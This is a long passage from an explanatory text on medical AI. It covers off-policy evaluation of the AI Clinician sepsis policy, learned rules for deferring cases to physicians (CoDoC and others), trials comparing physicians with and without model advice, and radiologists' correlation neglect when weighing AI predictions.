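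The program sorts patients into 750 states. For each state and dose, it estimates from the records how likely a patient is to be in each of the other states four hours later. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Komorowski and the other researchers set the return at +100 if a patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. If 80% of patients survive after one dose and 90% after another, the expected returns are 60 and 80, and the program chooses the second dose even if most physicians chose the first. The resulting policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid on average than the physicians had given.

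Imitating physicians would not teach a program to make that change. Optimising outcomes is attractive because it can, but this also means that the program's advice is most valuable where it differs from the recorded decisions.

### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would do under a new policy from records of treatment under the old one. The most common method, importance sampling, gives each patient's record a weight:

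weight = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

Here b(a₁|s₁) is the probability that physicians would take the recorded action a₁ in state s₁, and π(a₁|s₁) is the probability that the new policy would take it. T is the number of decisions. The estimated value of the new policy is the average, over all patients, of each patient's outcome multiplied by that patient's weight.

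A policy of giving the vasopressor to all 1,000 patients in the earlier example would leave no one untreated, so the untreated patients in the record have a weight of 0. Physicians treated half of all patients, so if the record doesn't include the patients' appearance, each treated patient has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. Of the treated patients, 165 died, so the estimate for the policy is 165 × 2 = 330 deaths.

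If the record showed whether each patient looked gravely ill, the physicians' probability of giving the drug would be 0.8 for patients who did and 0.2 for the others. The estimate would then be 160/0.8 + 5/0.2 = 225 deaths, which is correct. The formula works only if the record contains whatever the physicians based their decisions on.

Long courses of treatment cause a second difficulty, because few records match the new policy at every step. Suppose the policy always recommends the same dose, and physicians chose that dose 60% of the time at each of ten steps. Only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of records would match throughout, so the estimate would rest on about 60 of 10,000 patients, each with a weight of 165. If 48 of the 60 survived, the estimated survival rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 90%. The average course in the AI Clinician's data had more than 14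 steps, and at 14 steps only about eight of the 10,000 records would match.

The weights also vary in practice. If one of the 60 records has ten times the weight of each of the others, the estimate is about as precise as one from 30 equally weighted records.

Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps an estimated survival rate from exceeding 100% by chance. The estimate is biased in small samples but approaches the true value as the number of records grows, provided there is no hidden confounding.

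### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues challenged the results in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). The original researchers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

The critics' most serious objection was that off-policy evaluation could favor an obviously dangerous policy. In most of their runs, it scored never giving fluids or vasopressors above the physicians' actual treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the estimate for such a policy uses only patients who received neither treatment, and these are the healthiest. They argued that this bias doesn't explain the AI Clinician's own score, because its policy recommends more vasopressor than the physicians gave.

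The explanation is right about the no-drug policy, but it also confirms that the method can give a policy a high score because the patients whose treatment matched it were healthier. The AI Clinician's higher doses show that it doesn't simply withhold treatment, but the patients whose treatment matched its advice may still have been less ill than the rest.

Jeter and colleagues also checked how well the program's model of patients fitted the data by simulating 2.5 million courses under the physicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records, and the average length was 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. This is a good match, but the model was built from records of that same policy, and the simulation doesn't test how accurate the model is when treatment departs from it.

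Jeter and colleagues also wanted the program's aim to include avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments can improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term and still worsen survival, so they preferred to reward survival directly. They conceded that four-hour steps are coarse.

The critics' attempt to reproduce the work is weak evidence against it, because they used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Including only these patients left out the decision of whether to start either treatment, which Komorowski and colleagues consider one of the hardest in medicine.

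Both sides put patient safety first, and the reply states that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use and needed prospective testing. The researchers who wrote the reply had also taken part in a group that published guidelines in January 2019 on using observational data safely for reinforcement learning in healthcare. Gottesman was the first author of those guidelines.

Researchers have since studied how clinicians respond to such advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) used a model based on the AI Clinician to examine how such a system might fit into intensive care. It treated whether clinicians with AI support do better than those without it as an open question. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines how advice affects clinicians' decisions. Advice may lead a physician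 to change a dose without helping the patient live longer. The claim that the AI Clinician's policy would save lives is still based on estimates from old records.

### Checks before bedside use

A hospital can start by restricting recommendations of treatments that physicians rarely gave. The AI Clinician could choose only treatments that physicians gave fairly often. Even so, in 237 of its 750 states, no more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation. A minimum percentage alone is a poor safeguard, because 5% of 40 records is two patients. The hospital should also require a minimum number of patients, and have the system give no recommendation when no treatment meets that minimum.

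Next, experienced clinicians should review old cases in which the model and the physician disagreed. They should see both treatments and the record up to the decision, without being told which treatment was the model's or whether the patient survived. Knowing that a patient died would make the physician's choice look worse. The review is easier if the model's policy is readable, as a decision tree is. Pace and colleagues trained their trees to predict antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 intensive care patients from eight measurements, such as temperature and white blood cell count. A reviewer can follow such a tree to the threshold that produced a recommendation.

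The reviewers have the same incomplete records as the model, so they can't know that a patient's skin was mottled if nobody recorded it. Silent running can help. The model runs on current patients and stores its recommendations without showing them to the treating clinicians. A researcher can ask a physician the same day why she chose a dose, without revealing the dose the model recommended. If physicians keep mentioning something that isn't in the record, the hospital should start recording it and retrain the model.

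Silent running also reveals faults that tests on old data miss. For example, an archive may list a blood test under the time the blood was drawn, even though the result arrived an hour later. A model tested on that archive would receive the result too early. With live data, the hospital can count how often recommendations come too late or rely on outdated measurements.

Silent running can't show whether following the model's advice would improve survival, because the patients still receive their usual care. That question requires a randomised trial. Silent running can only help the hospital decide whether a trial would be safe enough to start, and some risk remains even if reviewers find no dangerous advice. For example, in a unit with 20 patients, a model that gives advice for each patient every four hours produces 3,600 recommendations in 30 days. If 15% differ from the physicians' decisions,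 there are 540 disagreements. If reviewers check a random 300 of these and find no dangerous advice, the true rate among disagreements could still be as high as 1%, or about five dangerous recommendations a month.

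## Deciding which cases go to the model and which to the physician

A deferral rule determines, for each case, whether to use the model's answer or hand the case to a physician. Overall accuracy is little help with this choice because it doesn't show which cases the model and the physician each get wrong.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 new X-rays, of which 700 are easy and 300 are hard:

| | Right on easy cases | Right on hard cases | Right overall | Cases the physician reads |
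|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 98% | 75% | 91.1% | 0 |
| Physician alone | 95% | 88% | 92.9% | 1,000 |
| Model on easy cases, physician on hard ones | 98% | 88% | 95.0% | 300 |

The physician is more accurate than the model overall, but the best arrangement gives the model the easiest 70% of the X-rays, on which it makes 14 errors and she would make 35. The physician reads the remaining hard cases, on which she makes 36 errors and the model would make 75.

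### Comparing the model's errors with the physician's

According to *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026), classifiers that can decline to answer originated in Chow's work of 1957 and 1970. In the classic version, the penalty for declining is the same for every case. If that penalty is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the model answers only when it is at least 80% confident.

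Suppose a trainee replaces the physician and is right on 90% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. The model is as unsure as before, so this rule sends the trainee the same 300 X-rays. Overall accuracy is now 89.6%, lower than if the model had read everything. This is the weakness that Madras and colleagues pointed out in older systems. A rule that avoids it defers a case when

model's expected error > this physician's expected error + cost of her time

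Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that this comparison gives the fewest errors possible if the physician's time is ignored. On a hard case, the model's expected error is 25% and the first physician's is 12%, so deferring to her is worthwhile if the time for one reading counts as less than 0.13 errors. She prevents about one error for every eight hard X-rays she reads. On an easy case, the model's expected error is 2% and hers is 5%, so deferring would add errors even if her time were ignored.

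*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the loss for deferring a case to the physician as α × error + β, where α sets how much her errors count and β is the cost of consulting her. A hospital can also penalize a missed cancer more than a false alarm.

The physician may also have information that the model doesn't have, for example from examining the patient. The program then has to predict from the X-ray alone when that information will help.

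### Training the model and the rule together

Hospitals don't know these percentages in advance. They have old X-rays with correct labels and the physician's own answers, and a program has to learn from these how to classify and when to defer to the physician. Directly minimising the combined errors of the model and physician is computationally hard, partly because a small change in the model's parameters usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. Programs therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that falls as the pair improves.

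Mozannar and Sontag add one output, "defer", to the model's list of possible labels. All the outputs together sum to 1, and the largest one determines what happens. The loss for each training case is

loss = −ln p(correct label) − c × ln p(defer)

where c is 1 if the physician was right and 0 if she was wrong. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to pneumonia, 0.2 to no pneumonia and 0.3 to "defer", and the patient has pneumonia. If the physician missed it, the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and training only raises the output for pneumonia. If she found it, the loss is 0.69 + 1.20 = 1.89, and training also raises the output for "defer".

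With enough data and a flexible enough model, the outputs settle at values that reproduce the comparison of errors. If the physician is right with probability a, each label's output is its true probability divided by 1 + a, and the output for "defer" is a / (1 + a):

| | More probable label | Other label | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case (98% and 2%, a = 95%) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Hard case (75% and 25%, a = 88%) | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

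Theorists call a loss consistent if minimizing it trains the model to answer easy cases and defer hard ones to the physician. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) shows how to build a family of such losses from ordinary classification losses.

A team could instead train the classifier first, train a second model to predict when the physician is right, and compare the two. With unlimited data and flexible models, this works as well as training them jointly. Joint training can do better when the classifier is too simple to learn everything, because it can specialise in the cases the physician gets wrong. In 200 simulations with simple models, Mozannar and Sontag found that joint training raised the combined accuracy of classifier and expert by 6.4 percentage points on average. This required a setting that made the classifier ignore the correct labels of all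 cases the expert got right, and without it, joint training did no better than separate training. A classifier trained this way may be useless on the physician's cases, so a hospital couldn't fall back on it when the physician is away.

Joint training also helped when data were scarce. With 2,000 training photographs of everyday objects and a simulated expert, the pair was right on 70.1% of test images, compared with 62.3% for separate training. In another test, the expert's answers were labels recorded from online workers, who were right 95.2% of the time on average. Joint training reached 96.3% and separate training 95.1%. But the jointly trained model deferred 48% of the photographs and the separately trained model about 21%, so some of the gain may have come from using more human time. Mozannar and Sontag also ran an experiment with chest X-rays, but they simulated the experts.

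Consistency is a guarantee that assumes unlimited data and flexible models. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), this loss and its early extensions do not also guarantee that training will find a perfect division of cases whenever the chosen type of model can produce one. Newer losses guarantee this under certain conditions.

### Adding a rule to a finished model

A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it, because the manufacturer keeps it closed or the regulator approved it in a fixed form. Two-stage training keeps the model fixed and learns only when to defer to clinicians. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) describes one such system, CoDoC. For each case in an archive, CoDoC needs the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the correct answer.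 It uses these to estimate, for every score, whether the model or the clinicians did better.

Suppose 200 mammograms in the archive have a score of about 0.6, just high enough for the model to recall the women for more tests. Twenty of the women had cancer. The clinicians recalled 15 of these 20 and 18 of the 180 healthy women. Deferring to the clinicians at this score would therefore miss five more cancers than following the model, but avoid 162 false alarms. If the archive contains 400 cancers and 25,000 healthy women, deferring lowers sensitivity by 1.25 percentage points and raises specificity by 0.65 points. A hospital that values both equally should let the model decide these cases, while one that gives specificity twice the weight should defer to the clinicians.

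Few cases share the same score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Otherwise, many cut-offs would fit the archive equally well. Smoothing made almost no difference with large archives but helped on an American dataset that had only 26 cancers for tuning.

The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. English screening normally uses double reading, in which two readers interpret each mammogram and a third opinion can settle disagreements.

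| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

The fifth row is the most convincing. Compared with double reading, false alarms fell from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, without loss of sensitivity, and readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false alarms, although these rates imply about 20%.

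The other two settings involve a trade-off. When set for sensitivity, CoDoC found about 14 more cancers than double reading but caused about 250 more false alarms. The researchers count its specificity as no worse than double reading's because they allowed a margin of five percentage points, which is more than double reading's false-alarm rate. They also describe CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than double reading while using 15% of one reader's time. This setting caused about 100 fewer false alarms than double reading but missed about 13 more cancers.

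In an American test with a model from a different developer, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and cut readings by 53%. The sensitivity is uncertain because it is based on finding 29 of only about 30 cancers.

The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that choose which people in Bangladesh need a laboratory test for tuberculosis after a chest X-ray. CoDoC improved the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points but didn't improve the two strongest. To find out whether a better rule could improve those two, the researchers allowed up to ten separate score ranges for deferral and trained the rule on the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule hardly did better than the model alone. A hospital can run the same check on its own archive, and if the gain is negligible even then, no rule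 based only on the confidence score will help.

All these results come from old records. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The clinicians in those records had read every case, and they might perform differently if they received only the difficult ones. Testing this requires a trial with patients, such as the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening.

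### Deferring with or without the model's advice

CoDoC assumes that the clinician doesn't see the model's opinion. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) lets the program choose whether to show it. The study used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read, some with a model's predictions and some without. For each of 14 conditions, the program could accept the model's answer, ask a radiologist, or ask a radiologist who also sees the model's predictions. Seeing the predictions made radiologists more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others.

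The Oxford team calls this the first test of learned deferral on real medical images with human readings, although CoDoC had already used clinicians' recorded opinions. The table shows accuracy on this dataset (Collab-CXR) and on two larger ones.

| Dataset | Model | Radiologist | Radiologist with advice | Ordinary deferral | Deferral with optional advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
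| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, ordinary deferral did no better than the model alone. The version with optional advice reached 97.5% and deferred 38.2% of cases.

Sun and colleagues suspect that ordinary deferral overfitted, meaning that it learned chance patterns in a small dataset. The model was clearly better than the unaided radiologists at recognising fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart and fractures. Since their overall accuracy was almost the same, the radiologists must have been better at other conditions, and assigning each condition to whichever was better at it would have been more accurate than using either alone. The training apparently failed to find this division, so it's unclear how much of the improvement to 97.5% came from the advice and how much from more successful training.

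The program reached 97.5% even when its only input was the name of the condition. Adding the model's prediction and the radiologists' answers made no difference, and adding the image usually made the results worse. The rule could therefore be a list of 14 conditions with the best option beside each. One likely reason the other inputs didn't help is that 324 X-rays are very few for learning which of 2,048 image features indicate a difficult case. Another is that the radiologists had read different combinations of X-rays, so the team pooled their answers into one imaginary reader. Pooling hides the strengths of individual radiologists and leaves mainly the differences between conditions.

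A rule based only on the condition may not save much work, because it defers the same conditions on every X-ray. If it defers 38% of decisions, or about five of 14 conditions, a radiologist still has to open every image. A hospital would also need several radiologists per image to reproduce the pooled reader. The study reports only accuracy, which can be high even when a reader misses every case of a rare condition. If 2% of patients have the condition, a reader who always answers "absent" is 98% accurate.

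The two larger datasets had real readings by individual radiologists, but none made with advice. The researchers simulated both the model and the advised radiologists by changing correct answers to wrong ones, with a different error rate for each condition. These tests show that the program can detect differences in error rates when they exist, but they can't confirm that real advice would produce them. On all three datasets, a simple loss for predicting who will be right did better than a deferral loss with theoretical guarantees. Their best results on Collab-CXR were 97.5% and 94.4%, respectively.

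A list of conditions is a sensible first rule for a hospital because it is easy to check. A more complicated rule should replace it only if it performs better.

### Learning what one physician does well

To build even such a list, the hospital needs to know how often its own physician is right about each condition. If she reads eight test cases of one condition and her true accuracy is 88%, the standard error of her measured accuracy is about 11 percentage points, almost as large as her 13-point lead over the model on hard cases. With 100 cases per condition, the standard error is about three points, but 14 conditions would take 1,400 readings.

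Active learning can help choose these readings. The correct labels are already known, so the readings are needed to learn what this particular physician would say. *ActiveHAI* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two readings for each diagnosis and adds one per diagnosis in each round. Before each round, the program draws 100 random candidates per diagnosis and estimates the probability that the physician would label each one correctly. It ranks them by how far this probability is from 50% and picks a case near the middle of the ranking. In the paper's experiments, these cases gave better results than the cases closest to 50%, which uncertainty sampling would pick.

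ActiveHAI uses what it learns to combine the physician's answer with the model's prediction instead of deferring. In one example, a pathologist looks at a slide of colon tissue and says "adenoma", a benign tumour. The program uses the pathologist's earlier answers to turn this into probabilities of 0.66 for adenoma and 0.21 for a serrated lesion. The model gives 0.31 and 0.63. Multiplying the two probabilities for each diagnosis and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives adenoma a probability of 0.59, so the pathologist's answer stands.

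The table shows the accuracy of the combination for one ophthalmologist and one pathologist, after three or eight readings per diagnosis.

| | Physician alone | Model alone | 3 random | 3 chosen | 8 random | 8 chosen | All readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy, five grades | 51.8% | 48.9% | 56.1% | 58.0% | 59.8% | 60.0% | 62.4% |
| Colon tissue, three types | 64.7% | 68.3% | 71.3% | 72.2% | 74.0% | 74.3% | 77.1% |

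A few readings per diagnosis were enough to make the combination better than either the physician or the model. Choosing the readings added one or two points at first, less than the variation of about three points between runs, and almost nothing by the eighth. The third dataset, on childhood diseases, had only simulated doctors. The method saves no time once in use, because the physician still reads every case.

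A deferral rule could use the same knowledge to reduce the number of readings needed. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses the cost of questioning experts while such a rule is being trained. Mozannar and Sontag instead train a small model on the cases an expert has read to predict where the expert errs, then use its predictions to fill in the missing answers for the other cases.

### Accepting, correcting or asking someone else

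In many hospitals, a junior doctor sees the patient first and a senior one is available for difficult cases. In *Online Decision Mediation*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2022) designed a program for this situation. After the junior doctor makes a diagnosis, the program accepts it, proposes a different one or asks the senior doctor, whose answer counts as correct.

The program can accept the junior doctor's diagnosis, propose a different one or ask the senior doctor, and it chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error, 0.1 for proposing a different diagnosis and 0.6 for asking the senior doctor. The model gives a patient probabilities of 0.45 for normal cognition, 0.35 for mild impairment and 0.20 for a risk of dementia. If the junior doctor says "mild impairment", the expected loss is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 for accepting and 1 − 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.65 for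 proposing "normal". Asking has a loss of 0.6, so the senior doctor sees the patient. If the junior doctor had said "normal", the program would have accepted, because the expected loss would have been only 0.55.

The model starts with almost no data and learns only from the senior doctor's answers. If it is confident but wrong, the case never reaches the senior doctor and the error goes uncorrected. The researchers therefore reduce the penalty for asking the senior doctor when the answer would teach the model a lot, which they measure with the same formula as BALD. A 30% reduction lowers the penalty to 0.42, and the senior doctor would then see the patient even after the junior doctor says "normal".

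The team tested this on records of 2,000 patients from an Alzheimer's study, with simulated junior doctors whose answers the program altered at random half the time. The method accepted 90 wrong diagnoses on average, compared with 305 for a version without the reduction. Another version, which asked the senior doctor equally often but did not account for what the model could learn from each patient, accepted 128. Results for patients with cystic fibrosis were similar.

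The program evaluates the junior doctor's diagnosis using only the probability the model gives it. It ignores how often that doctor is right, so a very good junior doctor's diagnosis gets no more weight than a poor one's. Errors are also most likely among the first patients, when the model has learned the least. The researchers suggest starting with a model trained on existing records. They also note that the simulation assumes doctors follow the program's proposals, which real doctors may not do.

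### New and changing physicians

Physicians join and leave, and a rule based on one physician may not suit the next. CoDoC learned from the answers of many readers, and in the English data it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose answers were not in its training data. This suggests that a rule for the average reader can be good enough when readers have similar strengths.

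A program can look for earlier readers who resemble a new one. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) groups people by the errors they make and trains a separate model for each group. A new person labels a small set of images with known answers, and the program assigns them to the closest group. That group's model then combines the person's answers with its own reading of the images. The paper also describes two methods for deciding when to defer to an expert. L2D-Pop adapts its rule to a new expert using a small set of that expert's answers, while EA-L2D relies on general knowledge of how experts behave.

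With *L2CU*, the average accuracy of two pathologists rose from 85.8% to 98.8% on slides of colon tissue. A third pathologist's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.3%, so the method normally excludes anyone who is more accurate than the model. The medical test is weak evidence about new physicians, though, because the dataset had only three pathologists and the researchers simulated the test answers from their error patterns. The tests on everyday photographs included many people whose labels were not used in training.

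Pitawela and colleagues leave changes in people's behaviour over time to future work. Deferral makes such changes hard to notice. Suppose the trainee who was right on 70% of hard cases improves to 88%. The rule still gives these cases to the model, which is right on 75%, so the improvement goes unseen. Sending the trainee 15 of every 300 hard cases at random would reveal it. After 150 such cases, the standard error of the trainee's measured accuracy would be below three percentage points.

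### When there are too few readings

If the physician in the first example has time for only 200 of the 300 hard cases, overall accuracy is 93.7%. It doesn't matter which 200 she reads, because she adds 13 points of accuracy on any hard case. Usually the gain differs between cases, and the program should send her the cases where it is largest.

Suppose a physician has time to read 100 of 200 X-rays, and the model reads the rest. On the 100 that are blurred, the model is right 60% of the time and the physician 62%. On the other 100, which show a possible collapsed lung, the model is right 80% of the time and the physician 95%. If the X-rays are ranked by the model's uncertainty, she reads the blurred ones and prevents two errors, whereas ranking them by how much her reading is expected to improve accuracy gives her the possible collapsed lungs, and she prevents 15.

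This ranking works for a batch that can wait. If cases arrive one by one, the hospital can raise the rule's penalty for each physician reading until the expected number of deferred cases fits the time available. CoDoC allows such a penalty. But the number of deferred cases still varies from day to day. If a department takes 1,000 X-rays a day and each has a 30% chance of being hard, usually between 270 and 330 will be hard. If its physicians have time to read exactly 300, they would run out of time on almost half of all days, so the department needs some spare physician time or a safe way to let cases wait.

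A limit on readings also affects which patients see a physician. If a model is less accurate for older women, a good rule should defer their cases to a physician more often. CoDoC did this for women over 70 without knowing their age, but it still caused more false alarms for them than the reader alone. Combining a model with a fair expert doesn't guarantee a fair result. In an experiment on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the model and three for a simulated expert, but 45 when the two were combined by a rule that compared their confidence.

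In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) train a separate model for each group of patients, such as men and women. Another program uses the image to set how much weight each model gets and determines whether to involve a clinician, within a limit on clinicians' workload. It needs the patients' group only during training. Zhang and colleagues report better trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and workload than with methods that address these aims separately. A hospital should still check its own rule for assigning cases by counting, for each group, how many patients a physician sees and how many errors remain.

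## Testing physicians and models on the same cases

A physician may read an X-ray differently when shown a model's opinion of it. To find out whether the two do better together, researchers need results on the same cases from the physician alone, the model alone, and the physician with the model.

Suppose physicians diagnose 75% of cases correctly on their own and 85% with a model's help. An experiment with only these two arms shows a gain of ten points. But if the model alone is right on 90%, the pair is five points less accurate than the model because the physician makes the final decision. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines complementarity by the stricter comparison, in which the pair must make fewer errors than either the human or the model alone. Two arms are enough to show a hospital whether the software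 helps its physicians, but they can't show complementarity without a third arm that tests the model alone.

Complementarity isn't always worth having. A physician who is right on 40% of cases and a model that is right on 45% are complementary if they reach 50% together, but 50% may still be unsafe. Ferrario and colleagues also point out that performance can improve overall but worsen for one group of patients, and that the definition doesn't account for the extra work.

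### Outcomes, cases and order

Accuracy on stored cases is the easiest outcome to measure. If help raises accuracy from 75% to 85%, about 250 independent readings in each arm give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Serious harm to patients is rarer, so detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would require enrolling and following up about 4,700 patients in each arm. Reading time also matters, because a small gain in accuracy may not justify a much longer reading.

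The choice of cases can favour either side. Test sets often contain a far higher share of patients with disease than a clinic sees, so false alarms affect the results less. Published cases may have been in the model's training data. Physicians tested without the model should still have the tools they normally use, such as reference books and internet searches.

Researchers must also decide when the physician sees the model's opinion. If she answers before seeing it, her first answer can serve as the physician-alone arm, but she might have corrected some errors afterward just by looking at the case again, without the model's help. If she sees the model's opinion first, she may never form her own. A third option is for her to read each case twice, weeks apart, once with the model and once without.

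### Model first or physician first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders of work. Seventy American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against, chose one, and proposed up to three next steps. Physician graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who had written them.

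The model was GPT-4 with special instructions. It analysed each case itself, then made a table showing where it and the physician agreed or disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. In one group, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians answered first and could then revise. Physicians gave the final answer in both groups.

| Arm | Average score | Where the figure comes from |
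|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 75% | First answers of the 43 who went before the model |
| Physician first, then model | 82% | Final answers of the same 43 |
| Model first, then physician | 85% | Final answers of the other 27 |
| Model alone | 87% | 30 of the model's answers, five for each case |

The abstract gives 90% for the model alone, which is closer to its median of 89.5%.

Physicians did significantly better with AI in either order than they did unaided, but they did not beat the model in either, so the trial found no complementarity. The rise from 75% to 82% also includes any gain the 43 physicians would have made from a second look without AI. The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about ten points or more.

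The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9% better on these parts. When physicians answered first and then consulted the model, their scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

When the physician answered first, the model's "second opinion" was often not independent. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, and in 3% when the model had. This happened even though the model was instructed to disregard the physician's answer. A physician may take such agreement as confirmation when the model is partly repeating her own view. A hospital can avoid this by getting the model's answer in a separate conversation before the physician's answer is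 entered.

In an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring, physicians who used ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve. Everett and colleagues credit the better result in their later trial to the new way physicians and the model worked together, since the model alone scored about the same in both trials. But 32% of physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so experience may explain part of the difference.

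How much physicians gain should also depend on how good they are without help. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested a model called PULSE on 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders. Its first choice was right in 57.3% of cases, compared with 23.4% for residents, 34.6% for junior specialists and 65.9% for a senior specialist. Five junior specialists then reconsidered their diagnoses after reading the model's. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their errors where the model had suggested a different diagnosis, but they also sometimes adopted its wrong suggestions. Only one senior specialist took part, so the study is weak evidence on whether senior specialists in general are better than the model.

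### Counting the same evidence twice

Physicians can take a model's advice seriously without becoming more accurate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read stored chest X-rays alone, with the AI's predicted probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The radiologists gave a probability for each finding and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The cases came from the same 324 patients whose X-rays Sun and colleagues used to train a deferral rule. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

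The AI, which had only the image, had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. But seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

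The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and less accurate when it was unsure, and these effects cancelled out on average. Extra information would not make someone who used all the evidence correctly less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence incorrectly.

Agarwal and colleagues describe their reasoning with this formula:

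log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

The likelihood ratio compares how often the AI makes such a prediction for patients with the disease and for patients without it. A radiologist who reasoned correctly would have b and d equal to 1 and would calculate the ratio among patients who look the same to them. The model that fitted best had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and its likelihood ratio was calculated without considering what the radiologist had already seen. The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, a mistake called correlation neglect.

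Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%. The AI also gives 40% because of the same shadow, so its prediction adds no information and she should stay at 40%. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she calculates a likelihood ratio of (0.4/0.6)/(0.2/0.8) = 2.7, multiplies her odds by it and arrives at 64%. With the estimated weights, she would arrive at 47%, which is still too high but closer to 40%.

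She can even adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose she sees the shadow clearly and estimates 60%, and the AI usually gives about 60% for X-rays that look like this to her. This time it gives 40%. She raises her estimate because 40% is twice the disease's frequency among all patients, but she should have lowered it because 40% is low for an X-ray of this kind.

Giving the AI too little weight would by itself only reduce the benefit. Correlation neglect is what allows a prediction to do harm. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out the consequences mathematically, depending on how much of the AI's information the human already has:

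- With little overlap, even a weak AI helps. As it improves, it eventually does better alone than with the human.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the human worse, a better one helps, and a very good one should decide alone.
- With a large overlap, showing the human the AI's advice is never the best option. The human should decide alone until the AI becomes the better of the two.

These results rest on the assumption that people don't get better at using the advice. They suggest that a radiologist gains most from software that uses information she hasn't seen, such as a pattern in years of blood tests, and least from a second reading of the image in front of her.

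Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, in their data, most cases should go to either the AI or the radiologist alone, which supports learned routing. Their AI was an academic model published in 2019, and their main results cover only two broad groups of findings. The mistake in reasoning could persist with a better model, but the balance of gains and losses would probably change. The average also obscures differences between radiologists, 48% of whom did improve with the AI's help.

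### Advice that is wrong on purpose

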